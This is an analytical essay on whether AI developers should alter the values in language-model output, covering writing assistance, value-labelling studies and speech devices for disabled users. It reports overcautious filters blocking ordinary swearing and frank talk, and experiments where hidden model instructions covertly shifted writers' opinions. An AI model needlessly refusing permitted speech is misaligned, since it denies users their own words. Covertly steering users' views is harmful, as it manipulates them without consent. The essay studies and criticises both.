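# Whether and How AI Systems Should Intervene in the Values Their Language Expresses

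## Whose words they are, and what counts as intervening

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help write many of the messages, essays and posts that people send and read. The values expressed in this text are its stated or implied judgments about what is good, right or important. The companies that build the models, the firms that put them into products and the governments that regulate both can intervene by deliberately changing those judgments. Intervening may restrict what people can say, but not intervening may do harm by leaving prejudice and one-sided influence in text that reaches many readers.

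Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a paragraph against same-sex marriage. The system can write it as forcefully as the user wants. It can soften the paragraph by expressing regret where the user wanted condemnation, or by conceding the other side's best point at the end. It can refuse. Or it can write the paragraph and attach a notice, for example that an AI wrote the text or that the text gives one side of a dispute.

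Of these, softening is the option that a user is most likely to miss, since a softened paragraph looks like a finished job. OpenAI (2025) treats a humbler case of the same thing as a fault in its Model Spec, which is a behaviour specification: a published document on how a company's models should behave. Suppose a firm has told the model to answer only in metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should give kilometres and mention that it cannot give miles. Kilometres alone, with no word about the conflict, would mislead the user. (OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that the firm has explicitly marked as confidential.)

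### Three situations of authorship

Whether any of the four options is defensible depends a good deal on whose words the paragraph will be.

In writing assistance, the user may want to tidy text they have already written, or may be halfway through a sentence that the system offers to complete. Readers take the result as the user's own words, and the user has to answer for them. If the system softens the views expressed, it changes what the user says to other people, perhaps without the user noticing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, gives the similar example of a user who asks for better flow in an essay and probably does not want its content changed. On that reading, a paragraph that opposed same-sex marriage before the edit should still oppose it afterwards.

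Refusal also burdens some writers more than others. Most people whom a system turns away can write the text themselves. *Beyond Safety*, by Fiannaca, Bennett and colleagues, describes people who cannot do so easily because they use augmentative and alternative communication devices, which produce speech or text for people with speech and movement impairments. When a language model completes their sentences, its safety filters can make it harder for them to swear or talk about smoking. These users wanted the final say over anything a model wrote for them, with the power to approve, veto or edit it. A cautionary notice shown to the writer leaves the message unchanged, but readers may take a notice inside the message for the sender's own second thoughts.

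A commissioned draft is different because the user has no text yet and asks for one, perhaps to prepare for a debate, to write a character's speech, or to find out how the other side argues. No one has to believe what the draft says. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", a term that thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the company's document, explains with the cases of playing devil's advocate or another character. The user reads the draft first and decides what to do with it, so the user is responsible for how it is used and the company for having supplied it. A softened draft is poor work, but the user can send it back. The list of rules from OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes two that apply to such requests, one on presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and another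 on avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups. A developer who follows both has to decide where an argument against same-sex marriage becomes an attack on gay people.

Or the user may ask whether same-sex marriage is wrong, and the system answers in its own voice. The text then has no human author whose meaning a change could distort, the audience is the user, and the company is the obvious party to hold accountable. If the system declines to take a side, it doesn't alter anyone else's words, though it does affect what the user hears. The user already knows that a machine is talking, so a notice would have to include something else about the speaker, such as the rules the company has given the system.

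These situations can overlap. A student can paste a commissioned draft into a message and send it unread, which turns it into writing assistance. The system often lacks the information to distinguish them. OpenAI writes that when other firms use its models through its programming interface, the assistant cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees or does. The product a model is built into is usually better evidence of how its text will be used than the wording of the request. For example, text that a model supplies inside an email program will probably go out under somebody's name.

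### Reading the values in a sentence

Researchers need a way to name the values in a text before they can say that an intervention changed them. Many use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten broad values that he expects to find in every society. He defined them as goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The definitions below condense those in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), and the groups follow the summary in *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022).

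| Value | What it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
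| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

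Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. An act that serves one value tends to conflict with the values opposite it.

Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, applied the scheme to comments that people in India and the United States wrote about same-sex marriage and Islam. One Indian participant wrote "I don't think gay marriages should be legalized in India", arguing that legalisation would affect the country's "heritages" and its culture. The opening clause gives the comment's stance, or position on the issue, while the reason expresses its values. Shahid and colleagues name two values, tradition and security. Both fit the scheme's definitions, since "heritages" appeals to inherited custom and the fear for Indian culture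 is a fear for the stability of a society. Somebody else could take the same stance out of conformity, or out of benevolence towards a close relative whose feelings they wanted to protect. An intervention can therefore change the values without changing the stance. It can also change both, as when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rewrote this comment into a case for equal legal rights.

The labels need some care. In another comment on the same subject, a supporter of same-sex couples asked why society should interfere with them. Shahid and colleagues label that phrase with universalism because it complains of intolerance, so a passage can count toward a value by pointing to its absence. The same commenter warned that if a gay man marries a woman, both lives "would be ruined", which is labeled security. Security therefore appears on both sides of the dispute, once for a culture and once for two people.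 Schwartz and colleagues had already found reason to separate societal security from personal security. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not. Their revised theory has 19 values instead of ten, and they supported the finer division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz had from the start described his set of values as an arbitrary division of a continuum.

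GPT-4 labelled the comments first, and two of the researchers then reviewed its labels independently. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But both saw the same suggested labels, so they probably agreed more than they would have if they had labelled the comments from scratch. The method seems sound enough for finding large shifts across many comments, but less so for deciding what a single sentence means.

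### Where values can be changed

A developer has several places to intervene between the first collection of training text and the words on a user's screen.

**Training text.** The developer first trains a base model, a language model that only predicts text, on a very large body of writing. Adding or removing documents at this stage changes which views the model can express fluently. A base model is not yet an assistant, so it might follow the request about same-sex marriage with the requested paragraph, another essay question, or the kind of angry reply such requests get on a forum.

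**Ratings and principles.** Next the developer trains the model to be useful and to behave in chosen ways. In one common method, people rate sample answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how a person would rate a text. The developer then trains the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to mark down arguments against same-sex marriage, the language model will learn to write fewer of them, or milder ones, even though nobody wrote a rule about marriage. Written principles can shape a model in a similar way, and Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models toward principles they have published. Training a model in one behavior can also affect others. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person,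 may learn a general habit of putting its own protection ahead of the user.

**The system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon, with no new training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a system prompt update in January 2026 that made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational. Users may not know that such instructions exist.

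**Generation.** While the model is producing text, the developer can alter its internal calculations to favor certain wording, which is one form of steering. In reranking, the model writes several candidates and the developer delivers the one that scores best on some measure, such as a reward model's rating.

**Checks on the finished text.** A filter, which is a rule or a classifier, can block the paragraph before the user sees it.

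Interventions in **the interface** include notices and settings. A notice can change how people receive a text without changing its words. ChatGPT has a menu where users choose a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth. An approval button like the one Fiannaca and colleagues' users wanted would also be part of the interface.

Training happens before anyone knows whose words the model will be writing. If a developer trains a model to prefer gentle language in its own answers as a chatbot, the model may also soften other people's emails when it is used in an email program. The system prompt and the interface are designed later, for a particular product, so a company can fit them to the situation.

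### Leaving alone, compared with what

Every commercial assistant has been through training of this kind before customers use it. OpenAI notes that language models can continue any text, but that it has tuned its own on conversations, in which they play one part, the assistant. Leaving the output alone can therefore only mean leaving the default output alone, which is what the system writes before the intervention under discussion. If the proposal is to add a notice, the default is the paragraph without it; if the proposal is a new filter, the default is whatever the existing model and filters let through. When a system helps someone write, its output can also be compared with the person's own draft to see how much the system changed, but an answer in the system's own voice has no such draft.

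People chose the defaults, or at least the training that produced them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in the company's first specification, including taking an objective point of view and encouraging fairness and kindness. OpenAI argues that defaults make a model more predictable. When a user asks to debate politics, for example, staying neutral can conflict with helping the user explore ideas freely, and a model that had to work out the balance each time would be unpredictable. A hint in the conversation can override some defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override others, and nothing can override the rules at the top of OpenAI's order of authority.

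Even a policy of doing what the user asks is a trained behaviour that reflects a value. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it wants models to follow applicable instructions even where some people would dislike the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Refusal is not neutral either. Askell and colleagues hold that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and count excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm.

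The default also changes over time. OpenAI revised its specification in December 2025 and again in August 2026, and it said that its models in service did not yet fully match the October 2025 version. To find out what a system writes by default, someone has to give the request to a particular model on a particular date, since the specification alone will not show it. Shahid and colleagues' rewriting results, for instance, describe GPT-4 under the instructions they gave it. A company that deletes an old instruction to soften political arguments changes the text its users receive, just as it did when it added the instruction.

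## Why leaving the output alone can do harm

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant and decides to leave the views in its suggestions as they are. The case that this decision can do harm is an argument from omission, and it runs in five steps:

1. The text that a model learns from contains far more writing by some groups than by others, and more of some views than of others.
2. The model reproduces what is common in that text, including judgments about what is good or right.
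3. Companies put the model's suggestions in front of a very large number of writers.
4. The suggestions change what those people write, and perhaps what they think, and readers then receive the changed text.
5. A company that could have prevented this and did not bears some responsibility for it.

The first two claims are older than ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, did much to spread them, and later researchers cite it for the point that models pick up stereotypes and biases from their training text. For example, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, associated Muslims with violence in 66% of its completions and Christians in 15%.

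Training text can also bias a model in ways that are harder to see. English made up 93% of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3, although only about 5% of the world's people speak it as a first language. Johnson and colleagues suspected that American writing dominated the English portion and gave the model American values. The share of text in English can't confirm this, because people in India, Nigeria and Australia write in English too. How the model handled texts from other places is better evidence.

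### Summaries by an almost untreated model

The team tested GPT-3 between June and October 2021, before OpenAI opened it to the public. OpenAI was already adding content filters, but it had given the model very little of the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Each researcher picked well-known texts from a country they knew, and the team looked for values in them that might clash with majority opinion in the United States. They asked for summaries using two templates that OpenAI supplied, "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for a summary) and "Summarize for a second grader". They ran most texts six to twelve times. Here are five of the texts, with the team's own judgment of how many summaries kept the original value.

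| Text | Value in the original | Summaries that kept it | One that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's 1996 firearms law | Owning a gun is a privilege, and public safety comes first | 4 of 6 | A warning that the law will end "the right to self-defense" |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men who want a woman to resist and then submit | 3 of 9 | Dating advice that women do not want men who are "too nice" |
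| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | Germany's constitution obliges it to help | 6 of 20 | A statement in favour of limiting immigration |
| A French government text on secularism | Secularism unites the country | 1 of 12 | A claim that many people see Muslims as a threat |
| The UN convention on discrimination against women | Women and men have an equal right to decide how many children to have | 7 of 8 | A complaint that the UN's opinions on women are "all bad" |

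Johnson and colleagues call this tilt a bias, by which they mean something close to a standpoint. They compare it to the position from which someone takes a photograph, which nobody can remove from the picture but a viewer can work out. A bias in this sense may be morally good or bad. GPT-3's bias, its "American accent", favoured autonomy, individual rights and markets. If they are right about what a bias is, retraining can change a model's bias but cannot remove it.

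An American bias in the training text explains some of these results better than others. The firearms summary reads like a leaflet from an American gun-rights campaign, and even advises readers to contact their representatives. But the researchers also tried a 1964 speech by Malcolm X, who was American, and got output about lynching and the Ku Klux Klan that they decided not to publish. De Beauvoir's passage is ironic, and a model that misses the irony will get her values wrong wherever its training text came from. The researchers knew what kind of change they were looking for when they read the outputs, and they describe their examples as illustrative rather than statistically representative.

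They also found that documents written by many nations together, such as the UN convention, kept their values best. Their second example, a UNESCO text on the ethics of AI, is less convincing. The original requires developers to reduce the environmental damage AI does, while several of the summaries mostly praise AI as a tool against climate change.

Even on a strict reading, a model with almost no later training sometimes reversed the position of a text that someone had asked it only to shorten. This counts against the idea that developers could leave users' values intact by removing that training. It is weak evidence about today's more heavily trained products, and the 2021 model no longer exists.

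### Suggestions that move the writer

Anyone who has read a gun law can easily catch a summary that reverses it, but autocomplete works on sentences the writer has not finished yet. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment on whether an opinionated autocomplete assistant changes people's views on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw grey text continuing their post whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word or keep typing. GPT-3 wrote this text under hidden instructions. For one group, it was told to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad.

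Another 500 people rated the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

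Haste explains part of this shift, since people who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, still moved about half as far, and participants on average wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with their own view, and 30% noticed when it disagreed.

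The experiment had two weaknesses. It covered only one topic, which the researchers chose because few people hold entrenched views on it. They also asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end, by which time the assistant had already affected their answers.

Several of the same researchers addressed both problems in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, recording their plans before they collected the data.

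In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group had no help. A second group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. The people who used autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who had no help.

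The fixed list changed people's views less than the autocomplete did. If only good arguments mattered, reading them in a list should have worked about as well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore conclude that some of the influence comes from writing with the assistant, which leads people to put its viewpoint into their own text.

That explanation does not fit easily with the finding that views also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with autocomplete who accepted none of its words. Perhaps the suggestions still influenced what they typed. But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused them all are not a random group and cannot safely be compared with the people who wrote alone. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their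 opinion from it, or have the AI's points freshest in mind.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, with instructions to lean liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and saw a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment of the US Constitution, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote without suggestions did not change.

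Most participants were again unaware of the bias and its effect on them. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The researchers expected a warning to help because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

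A warning did have some effect in a different setting. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 people chatted with ChatGPT about an economic misconception. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the view that most economists hold. Warning people beforehand that the model was biased against their political party made it 28% less persuasive when the warning was strongly worded and 23% less when it was milder. Those people were in an open argument and could push back, which someone halfway through writing a sentence has less occasion to do. The warning also had a drawback in this case, since it left more people believing the misconception.

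### When nobody adds the bias

In all of these writing experiments, the researchers introduced the bias themselves, so the results give at least as much reason to fear intervening as to fear leaving the output alone. A company or government that wanted to change minds about the death penalty could add a similar hidden instruction, and most users would find the suggestions balanced. Jakesch and colleagues warn both of careless developers who shift opinions without meaning to and of commercial and political groups that could use an assistant to promote a product or a policy.

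The argument from omission also requires that default suggestions lean consistently enough to have a similar effect without any instruction to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues' set-up gives a reason to doubt this. They first put a single instruction before the participant's text, but when a participant argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 stopped following the instruction and continued in the participant's direction. They had to insert a second instruction just before the latest sentence to keep the model on its assigned side. Even then, only 62% of its suggestions supported that side when it was finishing a sentence the participant had begun. Without such instructions, an assistant would probably follow its writers even more readily.

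Jakesch and colleagues accept that the opinions in real products will usually be weaker than the ones they built into their assistant, but they argue that real exposure is much greater. Their participants used the assistant once, for about six minutes, whereas customers use one for months, millions of people share the same model, and the text they write with it can end up in the next model's training data. Naaman made a related point about elections to Science News, saying that moving 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result. These arguments are plausible, but they depend on the model leaning the same way for everybody. If a model mostly echoed each writer, its effects would not add up to a shift in one direction, however many people used it.

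Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, come closest to testing suggestions that nobody had deliberately biased. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers considered telling the model to give American suggestions, but in a trial run this instruction made little difference because the model offered Western suggestions either way. Its most common phrases included "is pizza because" for the food essay and "is christmas because" for the festival essay.

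With these suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. They mentioned Western things more often and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. This is good evidence that a default can change what people write without anyone intending it. But in the trial run, GPT-4o also echoed participants, adapting once their text gave some Indian context. The default probably matters most at the start, before a writer has committed to anything.

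The experiment was small, with 36 Indians writing with the assistant and 24 without, and none of its tasks involved a disputed moral or political question. Also, if someone's essay expresses a liking for pizza, that doesn't mean their opinions have changed.

The evidence about political defaults comes from conversations, in which the system speaks in its own voice. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on particular topics cancelled out. In their experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved, on average, 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured in that model. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports a similar effect around the 2024 US presidential election. The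 models leaned left, and some voters moved towards Joe Biden after talking to them, although the researchers had not designed the models to influence anyone's politics.

Models therefore have default leanings, and these can affect the people who talk to them. None of these studies asked people to write about a political issue with an unmodified assistant and then measured their views. The strongest results about writers, from Williams-Ceci and colleagues, show that an assistant can change writers' views, but we don't yet know how much an unmodified one does.

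### Whether the company only allowed it

A change of opinion is also not always harmful, since someone who drops a false belief after using an assistant may be better off. The case for harm therefore has to rest on a specific wrong. The clearest candidates are prejudice that reaches the people it is about, as with GPT-3's prejudice against Muslims, and influence that a writer does not know about and so cannot resist.

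Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one. A passer-by who sees a rotten stair in a stranger's building and says nothing has behaved less badly than a person who saws through a sound one. By the same reasoning, a company that leaves a lean in its model's output would be less to blame than one that puts it there, even if both influence the same number of people. This gives a cautious company a reason not to intervene, because if it gets the intervention wrong, it will have caused the harm itself.

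But a company that sells a writing assistant is more like the landlord than the passer-by. The landlord built the stairs, or at least chose the materials, and he collects the rent, so if a tenant falls, it is a weak defence that he pushed nobody. The company likewise chose the training text and decided to offer suggestions. In some products it also turned them on by default, as Agarwal and colleagues note of autocomplete in Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Since the company earns money from putting one model in front of many people, it is reasonable to expect it to pay for checking how the model affects them.

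How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it could have known. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues wrote that developers had tools for spotting discriminatory or offensive output but nothing comparable for tracking the opinions in a model's text. A developer could then honestly say it didn't know what opinions its model expressed. That excuse is weaker now that researchers have measured the positions of dozens of models on individual political topics.

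The company's most natural defence is that users can edit or ignore suggestions, and users do both. Agarwal and colleagues' participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, dismissed most of the rest within half a second, and often edited the ones they accepted. A writer who reads a sentence, keeps it and sends it has taken it on as their own, which reduces the company's share of the responsibility for it.

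The defence works less well for the writer's opinions, because being free to ignore a suggestion gives people real control over their words but perhaps much less over the effect on their views. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, the views of people who ignored every suggestion still shifted. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, so they could not discount it, and telling them about it made no difference.

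Leaving the output alone may also burden some writers more than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that each accepted suggestion saved Indian participants less time than American participants. They partly attribute this to the work of correcting suggestions that did not fit, but the evidence for that is thin. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and it looks statistically significant only because the researchers ran their test on 100 resamples of the same data.

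Unlike the writer, people who read an email or forum post cannot reject the AI suggestions that went into it, and they usually do not know there were any. If the text expresses a prejudice against them, the writer's agreement to it does not excuse the harm.

The company still has to decide what to do instead. Johnson and colleagues describe finding conflicts between values as a core responsibility for anyone who deploys these systems, and a company could meet it by testing its defaults and publishing the results. It could also turn autocomplete off when people write about contested issues. Changing the suggestions themselves is a bigger step, and the comparison with the landlord doesn't hold here, because everyone agrees what a sound stair is but people disagree about which views an assistant should suggest. If a company finds that its assistant's suggestions favour abolishing the death penalty,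 it could aim for the middle of public opinion in one country, an equal number of arguments on each side, or whatever the writer already seems to think. Each choice favours some views over others, and the company would be making it on behalf of everyone who uses the product.

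## Why intervening can restrict what people say

Most people who dislike an assistant's suggestion can ignore it and type something else. People who speak through a communication device often can't type at a useful speed, so a company's decisions about its model's suggestions affect them far more. Blocking or changing what a model writes is therefore hardest to justify for these users.

### How a device finishes a sentence

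Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually takes away a person's control of their muscles but usually spares the eyes. Many people with advanced ALS therefore type with a device that tracks their gaze across an on-screen keyboard and selects a key once they have looked at it for long enough, typically 450 to 1,000 milliseconds. *At times avuncular and cantankerous, with the reflexes of a mongoose* (Kane, Morris and colleagues, 2016) puts the practical speed at 10 to 20 words a minute, compared with 180 for speech. Some people are much slower, and *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 words a minute as an example.

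Devices have long predicted the next letter or word to make up for this, and a language model can predict a whole sentence. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) tested a method in which the user enters only the first letter of each word, except for common words such as "the", which the keyboard offers whole. The researchers gave these letters to Google's Gemini-3-Pro, along with facts about the situation, such as nearby objects and the speaker's mood. The model returned five sentences for the user to choose from.

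The letters alone can fit many sentences. Someone who enters "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" may mean "he wanted to go out and play", but "how we think governs our actual perception" fits too. With the extra facts, at least one of the five sentences had the right meaning in up to 88% of cases. On a harder test, which used the opening lines of conversations about photographs, the figure was 73%, about double the figure without them. The team simulated the input, so no device users took part, and another language model scored the matches.

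Suppose the user wants to swear at a friend who has turned up late. If the developer removed most swearing from the training text, the model will probably rank the right sentence too low to make the list. If later training made the model gentler, it may offer a mild reproach instead. If a filter checks the finished candidates, it will delete the one the user wanted. In all three cases the user has to spell the sentence out. Twelve words take 72 seconds at 10 words a minute and six minutes at 2 words a minute, compared with about four seconds in speech.

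Fiannaca and colleagues, the Google researchers who described device users running into safety filters over swearing and smoking, argue that a device must support the full range of human talk, including frank conversations with doctors and intimate ones with partners. They report no case of a filter blocking either kind of conversation. Their short paper also doesn't report how many people they observed, which models those people used or how often the filters got in the way. It dates from around September 2022, before ChatGPT, and none of the newer studies of communication devices covered here measured how often a current model's filter stops a user.

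Developers could easily miss the problem. For the test on conversations about photographs, Lacosse and colleagues left out sentences containing slang or pejoratives. Kane and colleagues describe an older collection of test sentences, written by online workers who imagined that they used a device. Most of these sentences are practical requests, such as asking for water. A filtered model could do very well on test sentences like these.

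Kane and colleagues interviewed seven people with ALS, most of them together with a partner or carer. They found that these people judged a communication device by whether it let them express their ideas and personality as they had before their illness, which the researchers call authenticity. One man had saved several phrases full of curse words. His partner said he hadn't sworn much before then, and did it partly because it was funny to hear it from the machine. Another man, asked what he would improve, put speed first and the ability to express sarcasm second.

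These interviews are good evidence that people say less when speaking takes extra effort, even though they took place before devices had large language models and most of the obstacles people described were slow typing and flat synthetic voices. One man said that he sometimes asks himself whether a remark is worth the trouble, and that "usually it's not."

### Four complaints

A user of a filtered device could complain about four things, and they apply to different interventions.

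The most serious restriction is being unable to say something at all. A filter imposes this restriction if it also checks what the user spells out by hand. One of Kane and colleagues' participants found that his keyboard's ordinary auto-correction sometimes removed the curse words he had saved. People who cannot spell and instead build their messages from symbols face the same restriction when their device has no symbol for the word they want.

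More often, intervening makes some things harder to say. Refusals and filters on suggestions both do this. Reranking can too, because a user who is shown five suggestions won't see one that drops to sixth place. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) similarly argues that a social media platform can restrict expression by ranking a post lower, without removing it or telling the person who wrote it.

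A device can also **say something its user did not mean**. Steering and rewriting are most open to this complaint because they replace the words the user wanted. Frisch and colleagues expect users to accept longer predictions as they tire, and warn that a high typing speed can hide the loss of a person's own voice. Removing every filter would not solve this, because an unfiltered model still favours whatever most people would say next. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, ask designers to let users express exactly what they want, "not just what is probable", and decide how much the model contributes.

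Finally, developers who add a filter can **treat its users as unfit to judge a risk**, which here is mostly the risk that a listener will take offence. Fiannaca and colleagues argue that developers who make this judgment for disabled people deny them the dignity of making it themselves and add to a long history of treating them like children. The complaint applies to any intervention that users cannot switch off, even one that takes them almost no time.

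A filter that users choose for themselves avoids this problem. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes three months in which its lead author, who has used communication devices full time for over a decade, spoke with the help of a model trained on his own messages. Before the training, he ran the messages through a toxicity filter, which removed 269 of 19,764. He swears and makes dark jokes in everyday life, but he did not trust a model to pick the right moment, so he left those for himself to type. The model's output was as inoffensive as that of a model a cautious company might have sold him, but he had made the decision himself and could still type a curse quickly.

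### Looking for the conflicts before building the filter

Fiannaca and colleagues want developers to keep pursuing safety but also to look for the other values it conflicts with. They recommend value-sensitive design, a framework from research on human–computer interaction. Designers who follow it list the people a product will affect, including those who never use it, ask them what matters to them, and look for conflicts between their answers. In one technique, value dams and flows, designers turn the values that people agree on into technical requirements and assess how serious each conflict becomes if the design favours one side.

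Designers are bad at guessing what users want, so they need to ask. Earlier research cited by Fiannaca and colleagues found that blind Americans from minority groups did not want an AI system to state the gender of people in pictures, because it might be wrong. Their own work found that blind women in India did want to know, because they sometimes had to ask strangers for help, and approaching a man could be unsafe or taboo. A designer who had spoken only to the Americans would have left the feature out, believing this was safer for everyone.

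When a communication device filters profanity, the clearest conflict is between the listener's comfort and the user's freedom to express themselves. The filter also raises a question of autonomy, because even a user who rarely swears may object to someone else deciding for them. Relaxing the filter only for disabled people would compromise their privacy, since they would have to reveal a disability in order to curse. Fiannaca and colleagues therefore prefer a setting that each user can change.

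Concerns about privacy can also restrict what people say, even without a filter. While Weinberg's app was recording his conversations for training, he noticed within two weeks that he was swearing less and avoiding some jokes. To complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app, which kept the remarks out of the record. To learn to sound like a particular person, a model needs a record of how that person talks, including the things people least like to have recorded.

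Value-sensitive design is better at finding such conflicts than at resolving them. A user may want to swear in front of a carer who would rather not hear it, and interviewing both will not settle whose wish should prevail. Fiannaca and colleagues acknowledge that different levels of filtering for different people raise hard ethical questions. They propose using value-sensitive design but do not report having redesigned a filter with it.

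### When losing help means losing speech

The argument is much weaker for most users of writing assistance, because they can type the words themselves. Even some people who depend on a device can do this. Weinberg averages about 31 words a minute on an ordinary phone keyboard without suggestions. Over the three months, he accepted words from the model in only 153 of 6,564 messages. He would have lost very little if the model had never suggested swear words.

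Losing an AI system's help prevents a person from saying something when saying it unaided would take so much effort or time that they would give up or miss the moment. How much delay they can tolerate depends on what they are saying. Some of Kane and colleagues' participants began writing online after their diagnosis because they could take all afternoon over a blog post. Jokes and retorts have to be immediate, and one woman said that her husband "wins every argument" now that she relies on a device. A filter that adds a minute's delay is therefore only a nuisance to someone writing a blog post, but in effect prevents a retort.

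People can also depend on a model for more than typing. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic and found that some used ChatGPT to translate the way non-autistic people communicate. A user who can type well may be unable to replace that help. But they also found that ChatGPT could erase people's authentic identity by hiding their autistic traits for them, so more assistance does not always lead to more self-expression.

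Weinberg's experience suggests that a user dissatisfied with one model may have few others to switch to. He wanted a model that sounded like him in both English and Spanish, and he and his colleagues tried several. After training, one no longer wrote coherent sentences and another gave answers that were too generic. They ended up having to choose between a model from Cohere and one from OpenAI. Weinberg is a researcher who could build his own app, but most users take the model that comes with their device. If the few companies that supply good models filter them in similar ways, a user whom one model blocks will gain little by switching, and the same gap will appear in the speech of everyone who relies on those models. The case against leaving output alone uses the same argument about scale, and the argument has the same weakness here, since nobody has measured how similar the filters are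 in practice.

Listeners have interests too, and may not want a machine to swear at them or their children. But people who speak without a device can insult someone whenever they like and take the consequences. A filter on speech devices protects listeners from disabled people when they have no such protection from anyone else, and I see no good reason for that when the speech is a curse or a crude joke.

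 Threats and sustained harassment are different, because there the model's speed adds to the harm.

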